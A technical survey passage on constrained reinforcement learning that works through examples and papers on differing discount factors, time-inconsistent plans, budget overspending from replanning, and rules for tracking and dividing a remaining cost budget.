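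None of the policies the agent uses has to be optimal. In a simulation with 1,000 stretches of 10 steps, the agent in R1 switched between always leaving and always staying. Neither policy is a solution, but the agent spent an average of one third of its time in R1. The main theorem assumes that some policy meets every requirement with some margin, that rewards are bounded, and that each stretch gives an unbiased estimate of the current policy's average. Then the long-run averages meet the requirements with probability one, and the expected average reward is within ηB²/2 of the best possible, where B bounds how far a single step's reward can be from its requirement. In a larger simulation with four regions to monitor, all 100 runs of 200,000 steps met the requirements.

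The guarantee applies to long-run averages and doesn't carry over to a discounted budget. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first 20 steps make up 88% of the total weight. An agent that starts with a cost penalty of zero can incur high costs during those steps and still bring its long-run average within the limit afterward.

More recent work keeps the idea but varies how the penalty changes. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026) applies it to groups of agents and uses a fixed step size, so the multiplier need not settle at its optimum, although it came close in the experiments. Yu and colleagues replace the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty function. The agent keeps a running tally of violations, and the penalty for further violation is zero while the tally is below zero, then rises in proportion to it up to a cap.

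The benefit is that the reward function stays fixed during learning, whereas each multiplier update gives the learner a new reward to plan for. Yu and colleagues prove that over T steps, both the lost reward and the total violation grow no faster than about the square root of T. Their method is the first computationally efficient one to achieve this for the broad class of average-reward problems they study.

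### Different discount factors

All of the results for discounted budgets so far use the same γ for reward and cost. Feinberg and Shwartz, in *Mixed Criteria*, explain why the two discount factors might differ. Production costs fall as workers gain experience, and computer components get cheaper at a roughly exponential rate. These rates are unrelated to the interest rate that discounts the revenue. If money has a discount factor of 0.99 and using a machine becomes about 9% cheaper at each step, the effective discount factor for the cost is 0.9.

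Write γr for the discount factor of the reward and γc for that of the cost. Leaving out the constant λd, the Lagrangian is the expected value of

Σ γr^t · rt − λ · Σ γc^t · ct = Σ γr^t · [ rt − λ · (γc/γr)^t · ct ].

The weight on cost at time t is therefore λ(γc/γr)^t. If the two discount factors are equal, the weight stays at λ. If γc is smaller than γr, it decays to zero. For example, with γc = 0.9 and γr = 0.99, the weight falls by a factor of 1.1 at every step and is below 1% of its initial value after 50 steps. If γc is larger than γr, the weight grows without limit.

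The occupancy argument also fails, because reward now depends on an occupancy measure computed with γr and cost on one computed with γc. A stationary policy can match either measure, but generally not both.

Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, reaches a related conclusion from axioms about combining objectives. If objectives have different discount factors, no single reward that depends only on the current state and action can represent them all. Pitis's solution adds one parameter for each objective.

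### A plan that waits

The one-state process shows how large the effect can be. Acting still gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and the budget is still 1, but the discount factor is now 0.99 for reward and 0.9 for cost.

At step t, acting adds 0.99^t to the total reward and 0.9^t to the total cost, so it yields 1.1^t units of reward per unit of cost. Because this ratio grows with t, the best plan waits until the agent can act at every remaining step without exceeding the budget of 1. Acting at every step from T onward has a total cost of 10 × 0.9^T, which is 0.985 for T = 22 and more than 1 for T = 21. The remaining 0.015 of the budget lets the agent also act at step 21 with a probability of about 0.14.

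The prices lead to the same policy. The supporting λ is 1.1^21, or about 7.4. The price is above 1 through step 20, so acting isn't worth its cost. It is exactly 1 at step 21, where the agent randomizes, and below 1 from step 22 onward.

| Behavior | Discounted reward | Discounted cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Act once, at step 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Act with probability 0.1 at every step | 10 | 1 |
| Wait, act with probability 0.14 at step 21, then always act | 80.3 | 1 |
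| Replan at every step with the full budget | 0 | 0 |

With only one state, a stationary policy must act with the same probability at every step, and the best such probability is 0.1. This policy earns about an eighth as much as the time-dependent plan.

An agent that replans at every step with the full budget does even worse. At step 0 it plans to wait for 21 steps. At step 1 it faces the same problem and makes the same plan, so it never acts. It stays within its budget but earns nothing.

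Fixing λ does not help if the agent counts time from zero whenever it replans. At each new start the weight on cost is 7.4 again, so acting does not seem worthwhile. The agent has to keep the original schedule of weights, so it has to know how many steps have passed since the first plan. Unlike in the three-state example, the inconsistency here comes from Strotz's mechanism. Even with a fixed λ in place of the budget, the weight of cost relative to reward depends on how far ahead the agent is looking, so its preferences shift as the date approaches.

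Swapping the two discount factors, so that reward has 0.9 and cost has 0.99, reverses the conflict. The best plan is then to act immediately and never again. An agent that replans with the full budget therefore acts at every step and exceeds the budget.

### What holds in general

Feinberg and Shwartz's *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria* (1994) proves that the loss from stationary policies extends beyond such examples. It considers an agent that maximizes a sum of discounted rewards with different discount factors. In some problems with finitely many states and actions, every stationary policy, randomized or not, falls short of the best value by at least some fixed amount. But every finite problem of this kind has an optimal policy that becomes stationary after some step.

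Their follow-up, *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* (1995), adds constraints. If any policy meets them, some optimal policy is stationary and deterministic from some step onward. Before that step it may randomize, but this adds at most as many extra actions in total as there are constraints. The waiting plan has this form, with one budget and one random choice, at step 21.

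*Markov Decision Processes with General Discount Functions* (Carmon, 2007), a student report supervised by Shwartz, explains why the policy eventually stops changing. Adding time to the state turns the problem into an ordinary discounted problem that uses the largest discount factor. Each faster-fading term then has a weight that shrinks with time, such as (γc/γr)^t for the cost. With finitely many states and actions, any action that is suboptimal for the slowest-fading term loses at least some fixed amount on that term. After enough steps, the other terms can no longer make up for that loss, so from then on the agent has to choose an action that is optimal for the slowest-fading term alone. If several actions tie on that term, the same argument applies to the next slowest.

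Applying Carmon's formula to the waiting example at λ = 7.4 gives a rough idea of how conservative the bound is. The smallest loss of reward from a mistake is 1, which is the loss from waiting once. The largest effect cost can still have at step t is 10 × 7.4 / 1.1^t, which first falls below 1 at step 46. The formula therefore guarantees that the agent always acts from step 46 onward, while under the optimal plan it always acts from step 22 onward.

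The late policy ignores cost almost entirely and acts forever, because costs that far ahead barely count toward the original budget. Measured from step 22, however, its discounted cost is 10. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the discounting represents. If the machine really becomes cheaper to use, using it heavily later is fine. If the cost is harm to people, a designer who picks a low γc for convenience has in effect told the agent to postpone the harm.

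Computing such policies is possible but gets harder as the number of discount factors grows. *Constrained dynamic programming with two discount factors* (1999) gives an algorithm for minimizing one discounted cost under a limit on another with a different discount factor. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* cites a result by Feinberg that with many constraints, each with its own discount factor, even deciding whether any policy satisfies them all is NP-hard.

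Dolgov and Durfee (2005), in *Stationary Deterministic Policies for Constrained MDPs*, make the problem manageable by searching only among stationary policies that don't randomize. In the waiting example, this restriction would rule out every useful policy, because always acting costs 10, which is over budget, and the only alternative is never to act.

### When no optimal policy exists

A finite problem with several discount factors, all below 1, has an optimal policy if it has any feasible one. This can fail when one criterion is undiscounted. *A Weighted Markov Decision Process* combines discounted reward with long-run average reward and finds that time-varying policies can beat every stationary one, and that an optimal policy might not exist.

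Savas, Verginis and colleagues (2021), in *On Minimizing Total Discounted Cost in MDPs Subject to Reachability Constraints*, give a simple example. An agent has to reach a target with the highest possible probability while keeping its discounted cost as low as possible. In its starting state, it can wait for free or move to the target at a cost of 1. Since it can always reach the target, it must do so with probability 1, but it has no deadline.

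Suppose the agent moves with probability δ at every step, and let β be the discount factor. Its expected discounted cost is

δ / (1 − β(1 − δ)).

With β = 0.9, the cost is about 0.092 for δ = 0.01 and about 0.0099 for δ = 0.001. The cost approaches zero as δ does, but at δ = 0 the agent never arrives, which violates the constraint. Every policy that meets the constraint has a higher cost than another that also meets it but waits longer, so no policy is optimal.

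Savas and colleagues note that even if waiting costs 0.1 per step, there is still no optimal policy when β is small enough (by direct calculation, the threshold is 0.9). They also prove that stationary policies can always come as close as desired to the lowest achievable cost. With two discount factors below 1, by contrast, stationary policies can remain a fixed distance from the optimum.

The choice among near-optimal policies matters once the agent replans. With β = 0.9, a plan to wait 50 steps and then move has a discounted cost of about 0.005 and is certain to reach the target. But an agent that makes this plan again at every step keeps restarting the wait and never moves. An agent that moves with probability 0.01 at each step will still reach the target with probability one, however often it readopts this policy.

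## How much can an agent overspend by replanning with the full budget?

An agent that replans with the full budget d at every step can run up a total discounted cost of up to d/(1 − γ), even though each plan it makes is within the budget. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, that is 100 times the budget. This worst case assumes that costs are never negative and that the agent can always find a plan within the budget.

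### The three-state example

In the three-state example, the agent has a budget of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, and it solves the problem again in each state.

| State | New plan | Cost of the plan, seen from that state | Cost of the step taken, seen from s0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| s0 | spend in s0, then save | 1 | 1 |
| s1 | spend in s1, then save | 1 | 0.9 |
| s2 | spend in s2 | 1 | 0.81 |

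The total cost is 2.71, against a budget of 1. The agent behaves as if it had no budget. If it replans only once, on reaching s1, and then follows the new plan, it spends in s0 and s1, for a total cost of 1.9.

### Bounds on the total

Suppose an agent follows its first plan for k steps and then replans once with the full budget. The first plan has an expected discounted cost of at most d. Its later costs can't be negative, so its first k steps cost at most d on their own. The new plan also costs at most d, measured at the date of replanning, or γ^k · d measured from the start. The total is therefore at most

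d(1 + γ^k),

which is nearly twice the budget if the agent replans early.

Now suppose the agent replans every k steps. It carries out only the first k steps of each plan, and these cost at most d measured at the date of that plan. The plans begin at times 0, k, 2k and so on, so the total is at most

d + γ^k · d + γ^(2k) · d + … = d / (1 − γ^k).

Neither argument requires the plans to be optimal. The bounds hold for any agent whose plans all respect the limit.

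| Steps before replanning (k) | One replan, γ = 0.9 | Every k steps, γ = 0.9 | One replan, γ = 0.99 | Every k steps, γ = 0.99 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.9 d | 10 d | 1.99 d | 100 d |
| 10 | 1.35 d | 1.5 d | 1.9 d | 10.5 d |
| 100 | 1.00 d | 1.00 d | 1.4 d | 1.6 d |

With γ = 0.99, roughly the first 100 steps account for most of the discounted weight on costs. An agent that replans at every step receives 100 budgets in that time, and one that replans every ten steps receives ten. These counts are close to the exact bounds. If the agent replans only every 100 steps, discounting makes the second budget count for 37% as much as the first.

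When k is 1, the agent carries out only the first step of each plan, so any savings it plans for later steps never happen. The limit on the total discounted cost becomes a limit of d on the expected cost of each step.

A designer who knows how often the agent replans can use the bound to choose a budget for each plan. Giving each plan (1 − γ^k) · B keeps the total within B. In the three-state example with B = 1 and replanning at every step, each plan gets 0.1. The agent then spends with probability 0.1 in each state, for a total cost of 0.271 and a reward of 0.561. This is much less than the reward of 3 that an agent earns by keeping to its first plan under the same overall limit.

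### An example that reaches the bound

The three-state example has only three planning dates, so its total can't exceed 1 + 0.9 + 0.81, and the agent spends exactly that. The total reaches the infinite sum if the chain continues with states s3, s4 and so on, where spending still costs 1 in every state and the reward for it keeps falling, to 1/2, 1/4 and so on.

From any state, the current step yields more reward per unit of budget than any later one, so the best plan is always to spend the whole budget immediately and then save. An agent that replans at every step therefore spends at every step, for a total cost of 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). If it replans every k steps, it spends only on the first step of each stretch, and its total cost is 1/(1 − γ^k). The same chain therefore reaches the bound for every k.

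The example doesn't depend on having infinitely many states. The one-state process with a discount factor of 0.9 for reward and 0.99 for cost reaches the bound too. An agent that replans there at every step has a total discounted cost of 100 against a budget of 1. (The bound uses the discount factor for cost.)

How close an agent comes to the bound depends on when its plans incur their costs. In both examples the agent reaches the bound because each plan uses its whole budget at the first step. If every plan postpones its costs, as in the waiting example, an agent that keeps replanning spends nothing.

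### When no plan meets the limit

The discounted version of Haviv's example exceeds these bounds. The agent incurs no cost at x and replans one step later with a budget of 0.1125. If every new plan respected that limit, the total could be at most 0.9 × 0.1125, or about 0.101, but the actual total is 0.135.

The bound fails because the agent has no choice in chain 1, where the cost is 0.2, so no plan made there can meet a limit of 0.1125. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) tests for this by computing the lowest discounted future cost that any policy can achieve from a state and checking whether it is within the budget. The bounds above require every state where the agent replans to pass this test.

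An agent that finds no plan within its limit needs a fallback. If it then takes the cheapest plan available, a similar bound still holds, with d replaced at each replanning state by the larger of d and the lowest achievable cost. For the discounted version of Haviv's example this gives

0.9 × (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1125) ≈ 0.141,

and the actual 0.135 is below it.

The bounds fail more severely when costs can be negative. A plan can then go far over the budget at first and still meet the limit by offsetting the excess with negative costs later. An agent that replans before those later steps may never offset the excess, and the size of d does not limit how far over the budget it goes.

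Replanning can also break limits on other quantities. In *When the optimal policy is independent of the initial state*, Osogami and Morimura (2015) rework their travel example to limit the variance of travel time to 360 squared minutes. The best plan has a variance of 358.5. A traveler who replans halfway again takes the detour whatever the traffic, this time because the direct road has a variance of 1,124 when it is busy, which would break the limit from that point on. This raises the variance of the whole journey to 576, which is 60% over the original limit.

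### Which systems are exposed

An agent risks overspending if it solves the constrained problem again during execution and gets the full cost limit each time. An agent that trains a policy once and then runs it doesn't do this. For example, Constrained Policy Optimization (Achiam et al.) solves a new constrained problem at every training update, but it always measures cost from the same starting distribution. After training, the agent applies the resulting stationary policy without replanning.

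Such a policy can still exceed its budget for other reasons. Achiam and colleagues prove that the cost after one update is at most

d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²,

where δ limits how much the policy may change in one update. The number ε is the largest change in expected cost, over all states, from following the new policy for one step and the old one afterward. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the extra term is about 1,400 times ε. This is a loose guarantee, but the possible excess comes from approximation during training, so it doesn't grow with the number of steps the agent executes.

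Model predictive control (MPC), also called receding-horizon control, is more exposed to this overspending. An MPC controller plans a fixed number of steps ahead, carries out the first step, measures the new state and plans again. Many reinforcement learning agents do the same with a world model, a learned simulator of their environment. According to *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026), most of these agents plan by sampling many action sequences and use the constraint only to score or filter them. The paper's planner instead imposes a learned safety condition at every step, so it has no cumulative budget to renew.

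SafeDreamer is a sampling planner whose algorithm shows which budget each planning call receives. Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDreamer*, tested it mainly on simulated robots that had to reach targets without hitting obstacles. At every decision, the planner works as follows:

1. It samples 500 action sequences of 15 steps from the current state and predicts their rewards and costs with the world model.
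2. It computes each sequence's average cost per step and multiplies this by the length of an episode. The sequence counts as safe if the result is below a limit b.
3. If there are enough safe sequences, it keeps those with the highest reward. Otherwise it keeps the sequences with the lowest cost.
4. It samples again around the sequences it kept, for six rounds in all, and then carries out one action.

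The planner receives the current state and b, but not the cost the agent has already incurred in the episode. It therefore replans with the full limit at every step.

Scaling the predicted cost up to a whole episode greatly reduces how much the agent can overspend by replanning. With b = 2 and an episode of 1,000 steps, the predicted cost of a 15-step sequence has to be below 0.03. In the worst case, the agent could incur almost 0.03 at every step while always planning to incur nothing afterward. Its total would approach 30, or 15 times the limit. Without the scaling, each 15-step sequence could cost almost 2, and the worst-case total would approach 2,000.

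How much an agent can overspend also depends on the form of the costs. If a collision has a cost of 1, as in a driving task that Huang and colleagues also tested, any sequence with a clearly predicted collision fails the check. Only small predicted costs can accumulate without failing it.

SafeDreamer has another version that trains a policy in the world model and doesn't plan during execution. Training starts from states in the agent's recorded experience and compares the predicted future cost from those states, rather than from the start of the episode, with the full b. The resulting fixed policy can therefore spend as if its budget were renewed during the episode. In the three-state example, an agent that spends in s0 and s1 has a future cost of 1.9 from s0, 1 from s1 and 0 from s2. These costs average 0.97, so a limit of 1 on the average would allow the policy, although it costs 1.9 from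 the start.

In the experiments, the version with a trained policy earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier world-model method, with 94.3% less cost. Huang and colleagues aimed for almost no cost, and set b to 2 instead of 0 mainly because the learned models predicted small costs even in safe states. Such tests provide little evidence about renewed budgets, because renewing a budget of zero leaves it at zero. The experiments also don't compare a planner that gets the full limit at each step with one that gets only what is left, so they don't isolate the overspending caused by renewing the budget.

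Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a similar sampling planner for continuous control. They add a penalty to predicted costs where the world model is uncertain, then require the discounted total to be at most a limit C. Each planning call allows the full C, so replanning within an episode renews the budget. In small gridworlds, they instead solve a linear program for a whole policy before each episode and measure its cost from the starting distribution, so the budget isn't renewed partway through.

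Both methods have a partial safeguard that operates between episodes. After each episode, Ma and colleagues' method compares the actual cost with C and raises the uncertainty penalty if the cost was too high. One version of SafeDreamer similarly adjusts the weight it puts on cost after each episode, although the weight can't go above 0.1. Neither adjustment depends on why the agent overspent, so both also counteract overspending from renewed budgets. Because they happen only after an episode ends, they wouldn't help a system that runs a single long episode.

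*Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) likewise combines a limit on expected discounted cost with model predictive control. Any such combination can overspend if each planning call receives the full limit. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead sets the limit for each action based on the remaining budget and time.

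Splitting a long task into sessions can have the same effect, even if the agent never replans within a session. If each 100-step session comes with a new budget, the bound for k = 100 applies, which is 1.6 times the budget when γ = 0.99. Without discounting, the excess grows with the number of sessions, so a software agent that may spend $20 per session can spend $600 on a 30-session job. This is overspending if the limit was meant to cover the whole project, as a limit on total harm would be, but not if it was meant to renew, like a daily allowance.

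### How control engineers prevent overspending

Control engineers have long studied controllers that replan at every step. They call such a controller recursively feasible if every later planning problem has a solution whenever the first one does. Without random disturbances, the usual proof takes the previous plan, drops the step already carried out and adds a safe step at the end, which gives a plan that satisfies the constraints of the new problem. A large disturbance can invalidate this argument by pushing the system into a state where no plan meets the old limit.

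Recursive feasibility alone doesn't prevent overspending. In the three-state example, every new problem has a solution and the agent still spends 2.71. The controller also has to choose each new limit so that total spending stays within the original limit.

Yan, Goulart and Cannon (2018), in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Discounted Probabilistic Constraints*, do this for a problem very close to a discounted cost budget. They consider a linear system with random disturbances of any size, and count a violation whenever a certain combination of its state variables is too large. The constraint is

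Σ γ^t · P(violation at time t) ≤ e.

The discounted cost budget is e, and each violation costs 1. The first plan's limit is e. At each later step, the controller takes the rest of its previous plan, corrects it for the disturbance it has just observed, and uses the corrected plan's discounted cost as the limit for the new plan.

Because exact violation probabilities are hard to compute, the controller uses an upper bound on them from Chebyshev's inequality, which needs only the mean and variance of the state. Write ε_t for the limit at time t and c_t for the bound on the cost at that step. Yan and colleagues prove that

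γ · E[ε_{t+1}] ≤ ε_t − c_t,

where the average is over the next disturbance. Multiplying by γ^t and adding up over all steps makes the limits cancel, except for the first. The total expected discounted cost is therefore at most ε_0, which is e.

Replanning with the full budget fails this condition. If the limit is d at every step, the inequality becomes γd ≤ d − c_t, so each step could cost at most (1 − γ)d. In s0, that maximum is 0.1, but spending costs 1. Under Yan and colleagues' rule, the limit in s1 is zero because the plan costs nothing after s0, so the agent saves. In the discounted version of Haviv's example, the limits are 0.05 at y, which rules out action b, and 0.2 in chain 1. Their average, discounted by one step, equals the original limit of 0.1125.

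The limits can rise as well as fall. A bad disturbance raises the cost of the remaining plan and therefore the next limit, so the controller can always find a solution. The guarantee holds on average over disturbances, so a single run can still have far more violations than e.

In a simulation with γ = 0.9 and e = 3.5, the discounted number of violations averaged 0.83 over 1,000 runs of 100 steps. Yan and colleagues attribute the gap between 0.83 and 3.5 to Chebyshev's inequality, which greatly overestimates the probability of a violation. *Stochastic MPC with Dynamic Feedback Gain Selection and Discounted Probabilistic Constraints* (Yan, Goulart and Cannon, 2020) extends the method by letting the controller choose how strongly to react to disturbances. They tested this on a model of two connected tanks with a limit of 1.5, using 10,000 runs for each controller.

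| Controller | Discounted violations (limit 1.5) | Average running cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed reaction | 0.448 | 639.9 |
| Adjustable reaction, method 1 | 0.914 | 8.4 |
| Adjustable reaction, method 2 | 0.769 | 96.2 |

All three controllers stayed well within the limit. The best one used about twice as much of the budget as the fixed version and cut the running cost by almost 99%. Most of the fixed version's poor performance therefore came from how it planned rather than from the limit.

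Yan and colleagues warn against optimizing the plan that sets the new limit instead of reusing the rest of the old plan. Optimizing it could lower the running cost, but would lose the guarantee on total violations, because the new limit would no longer come from a plan that was already within the old limit. Neither paper tests the same controller with its limit reset to e at every step, so the simulations confirm the guarantee but don't measure how much overspending it prevents.

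Hewing, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018) address a related problem without discounting in *Recursively Feasible Stochastic Model Predictive Control using Indirect Feedback*. Their system must stay within a permitted region at each time with at least a given probability, which is always calculated from what the controller knew at time 0. They point out that a controller can satisfy this constraint and still reach a state from which it has a high risk of leaving the region. Requiring every later forecast to meet the original limit would make the controller too cautious or leave it with no solution.

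The controller divides the state into a planned part and an error, which is the accumulated effect of all disturbances so far. A fixed rule corrects the error, so the controller can calculate at time 0 how large the error is likely to be at any later time. It shrinks the permitted region by a safety margin for the error and keeps the planned part inside the smaller region.

When the controller replans, it starts the planned part from the last plan's prediction, even if the system is somewhere else. The measured state affects only the objective, so replanning can't change the distribution of the error, and the probabilities calculated at time 0 remain valid.

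Hewing and colleagues tested the method on a simple moving object that was allowed to exceed a speed limit at most 20% of the time. They ran 1,000 simulations for each controller, then repeated the test with an actuator a fifth as strong as the one the controllers were designed for.

| How the controller uses the measured state | Highest violation rate, correct model | Cost, correct model | Highest violation rate, weak actuator | Cost, weak actuator |
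| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not for planning | 10.3% | 10.41 | 21.7% | 130.10 |
| In the objective only (their method) | 8.0% | 7.76 | 19.8% | 91.22 |
| As a new starting point when possible | 6.9% | 7.71 | 11.0% | 145.68 |
| In the objective, with a penalty for predicted violations | not tested | not tested | 11.3% | 116.87 |

With a correct model, all three controllers in the first test stayed within the limit, and the paper's method performed almost as well as restarting from the measured state. Restarting also has a guarantee, but only under stronger assumptions about the disturbances.

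The test with the weak actuator shows the drawback of a constraint that refers only to time 0. The probabilities calculated at the start were wrong, and a controller whose constraints ignored the measured state could not correct them. Its violation rate rose to 19.8%, just under the limit. Adding a penalty for predicted violations reduced the rate to 11.3%, and the cost was still lower than with restarting.

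Engineers still use this approach. The controller in *Stochastic Data-driven Predictive Control of Linear Systems with Sub-Gaussian Disturbances* (2026) starts each new plan from the measured state if the problem has a solution from there, and otherwise from the state that the last plan predicted.

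## Can an agent replan safely if it keeps track of the remaining budget?

An agent can replan repeatedly without exceeding its expected budget if it limits each new plan to the budget that remains for its current situation. In a problem without chance, this is the original budget minus what the agent has spent. When outcomes depend on chance, the agent has to divide the budget among the possible outcomes before it learns which one occurs, and an unlikely outcome can end up with a very loose limit.

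### Problems without chance

Suppose an agent has a budget of b and takes a step that costs c. The rest of its plan starts one step later and counts for γ times its cost, so it can cost at most

b′ = (b − c) / γ,

measured at that later step. In the three-state example, the agent spends 1 in s0 and arrives in s1 with (1 − 1)/0.9 = 0. It therefore saves in s1 and s2, as planned. If it had saved in s0, it would have 1/0.9, or about 1.11, in s1.

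Dividing by γ at each step makes an unspent budget grow. If γ = 0.99 and each step costs at most 1, a budget of 25 grows to 25/0.99^100, or about 68, after 100 steps without cost. No plan can have a discounted cost above 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The budget passes that amount after 138 steps without cost, and it never restricts the agent again.

Replanning with the full budget can be too strict as well as too lax. Suppose the budget is 25 and the rewarding part of a task begins at step 138 and costs 1 per step forever. Discounted to the start, that part costs 100 × 0.99^138, or 24.98, so the first plan can include all of it. At step 138 it costs 100, so an agent that replans then with the original budget has to give up about three quarters of it.

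The subtraction rule is safe for the same reason as Yan and colleagues' controller. When we sum the discounted costs, the intermediate budgets cancel, so the total stays within the original budget as long as the remaining budget never falls below zero. To ensure this, the agent must reject any action whose total cost would exceed b even with the lowest-cost continuation. *Beyond Hard Constraints* proves that in a deterministic problem, a plan that doesn't randomize meets the original budget exactly when all its actions pass this test.

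A randomized plan can meet the budget and still fail the test. With a budget of 1.45 in the three-state example, the best plan spends in s0 and then spends in s1 with probability 0.5. After s0 the agent has 0.5 left, but spending in s1 costs 1. The agent therefore can't spend there under the test, and it earns 3 instead of 3.9.

The agent also has to remember its remaining budget, because it can't work it out from the current state. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows this with two actions that lead to the same state, one with a cost of 0 and the other with a cost of 1. If the budget is 1, the agent can take a risky action in that state only if it got there by the zero-cost action. A rule based only on the current state and action can't distinguish these two cases.

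### Subtraction after a chance event

In the discounted version of Haviv's example, the step from x has zero cost, so subtraction leaves the agent a budget of 0.1125/0.9 = 0.125 wherever it arrives. This is too small for chain 1, where the cost is 0.2 whatever the agent does, so no action stays within the budget. It is too large at y, where the agent takes action b because its cost is only 0.1. The expected cost from x is then 0.135, which exceeds the original budget of 0.1125 by the same amount as when the agent replans with the full budget.

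Subtracting the costs so far from the budget accounts only for the path the agent took. McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, points out that an expected cost depends on all the branches that could occur, so the costs so far may not be enough to determine whether a policy meets its limit.

The rule can also be too strict. The rover incurs no cost before it reads its sensor, so subtracting past costs leaves it the full budget of 5 after either reading. After a bad reading, it turns back and loses reward, as Ho and colleagues described.

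*Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) uses subtraction for a problem with uncertain transition probabilities. The agent has to collect a minimum total of a second reward, and it subtracts what it has collected so far from the requirement. This reduces the task to a small constrained problem at each step, but only if some policy can still meet the remaining requirement from the current state, a condition that fails in chain 1.

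Subtraction is the right rule when the limit applies to every run. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* uses it for language-model agents. After each turn, the system subtracts the actual, undiscounted cost and writes the initial and remaining budgets into the agent's input. Such an agent can also stop at any turn, so it always has an option that fits the remaining budget, even after bad luck.

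### The limit that keeps the first plan optimal

For an expected budget, the limit at y has to account for the costs on other branches. The third theorem of Chong and colleagues gives a formula for long-run averages. Let p be the probability that the process is in y at a given time, and let f be the average fraction of time it spends in bad states if it is somewhere else. With an original limit of d, the limit at y is

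d + (d − f) · (1 − p)/p.

The limit at y is looser than the original limit d if the other branches use less than d, and stricter if they use more. In Haviv's example, p is 0.5 and the only other branch is chain 1, where f is 0.2. The limit at y is therefore 0.125 + (0.125 − 0.2) = 0.05, which permits action a and rules out b. Chong and colleagues describe the 0.075 reduction as the part of the constraint that the agent has "spent" on the way from x to y.

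The original plan is optimal under this limit. Any continuation at y that respects the limit also keeps the total within d, so if one gave a higher return, the agent could have included it in the original plan, and that plan would not have been optimal. This argument does not use a multiplier.

Chong and colleagues' own proof does use one, and it relies on the conditions that Haviv's example doesn't quite satisfy.

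The same reasoning works for a discounted budget. Let K be the expected discounted cost before time t, and F the average cost from time t onward in states other than y. The limit at y is then

[ (d − K)/γ^t − (1 − p) · F ] / p.

For the discounted version of Haviv's example, this gives (0.125 − 0.5 × 0.2)/0.5, which is again 0.05.

Each of these limits assumes that the agent follows the original plan everywhere else, so using them all at once is unsafe. In the lottery example, the plan to squander after a win and save after a loss has a bankruptcy risk of 0.28, which leaves 0.02 of the overall limit of 0.3 unused. The formula allots all of this slack to the case after a win, giving a limit of 1.2, and allots it again to the case after a loss, giving a limit of 0.222. Using both limits in full would give a total of 0.1 × 1.2 + 0.9 × 0.222 = 0.32, which exceeds the overall limit.

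### Dividing the budget in advance

The agent can avoid counting slack twice by dividing its budget among the possible next states before it acts. Let V(s, b) be the highest expected reward from state s within a budget of b. The agent picks an action a and a budget b′(s′) for every state s′ that might come next, subject to

c(s, a) + γ · E[ b′(s′) ] ≤ b.

Each b′(s′) must also be at least the lowest cost achievable from s′. Then

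V(s, b) = max { r(s, a) + γ · E[ V(s′, b′(s′)) ] },

where the maximum is over all allowed actions and budgets.

To prove this, let b′(s′) be the cost, from s′ onward, of the best plan from s within b. These budgets satisfy the inequality, so the right-hand side is at least V(s, b). Conversely, take any allowed action and budgets, and follow the best plan within b′(s′) from each next state. The combined plan costs at most b, so it can't earn more than V(s, b).

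Chow and Pavone prove this result in *Stochastic Optimal Control With Dynamic, Time-Consistent Risk Constraints* for a fixed number of steps, without discounting, and for policies that do not randomize. Their result covers a family of risk measures that includes the ordinary expectation. An agent that may randomize can also divide its budget among the outcomes of a coin toss. With 0.5 left in s1, for example, it can assign a budget of 1 to heads, where it spends, and 0 to tails, where it saves.

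Bellman's principle holds again if the state is the pair (s, b), where b is the remaining budget. If the agent found a better continuation from s′ within the budget b′(s′), it could adopt it without using the budget allotted to any other state, and this would improve the whole plan. The rest of an optimal plan is therefore optimal for its allotted budget.

The agent also only has to carry forward the budget b, not the old plan or a record of past costs. If several plans are equally good, it can safely choose any of them. If it instead used a fixed penalty on cost, it may choose a tied plan that exceeds the budget.

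In the discounted version of Haviv's example, the budgets for chain 1 and y must average at most 0.125. Chain 1 needs 0.2, which leaves 0.05 for y. Yan and colleagues prove this inequality for their controller, so their argument applies here too. The total expected cost therefore stays within the original budget however often the agent replans.

An agent can assign an unlucky outcome far more than the original budget. Chow and Pavone illustrate their method with a machine that may fail, and the following numbers fit their example. The machine keeps working with probability 0.9 if it is maintained and 0.6 if it is not. A failure has a cost of 0.5, and the limit on expected cost is 0.1. Skipping maintenance has an expected cost of 0.2, so the agent must maintain the machine. It then assigns a budget of 0 to a working machine and 0.5 to a failed one. The average budget is 0.05, which is within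 the limit, even though the budget after a failure is five times the limit.

An agent that tracks its remaining budget can replan safely only if it can assign different budgets to different outcomes. In *Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space* (2019), the policy chooses an action and a next budget, but that budget is the same whichever state follows. No single budget works after x in the discounted version of Haviv's example, because chain 1 needs at least 0.2, and any budget of 0.1 or more lets the agent take b at y.

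### A fixed rule for dividing the budget

Searching over every possible division takes a lot of computation, so a formula would help. Chow and Pavone derive one in their 2015 paper. Adapted to a discounted budget, it is

b′(s′) = C_{s′}(π) + (b − C_s(π)) / γ,

where C_s(π) is the expected cost of the optimal policy π from s. Each next state receives what the plan will cost there, plus an equal share of any slack. The drawback is that the agent needs the optimal policy before it can use the formula.

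*Beyond Hard Constraints* replaces the optimal policy with the cheapest one, which the agent can find without considering reward. Let m(s) be the lowest expected cost achievable from s, and m(s, a) the lowest achievable after taking action a there. The agent may take any action with m(s, a) ≤ b, and its next budget is

b′(s′) = m(s′) + (b − m(s, a)) / γ.

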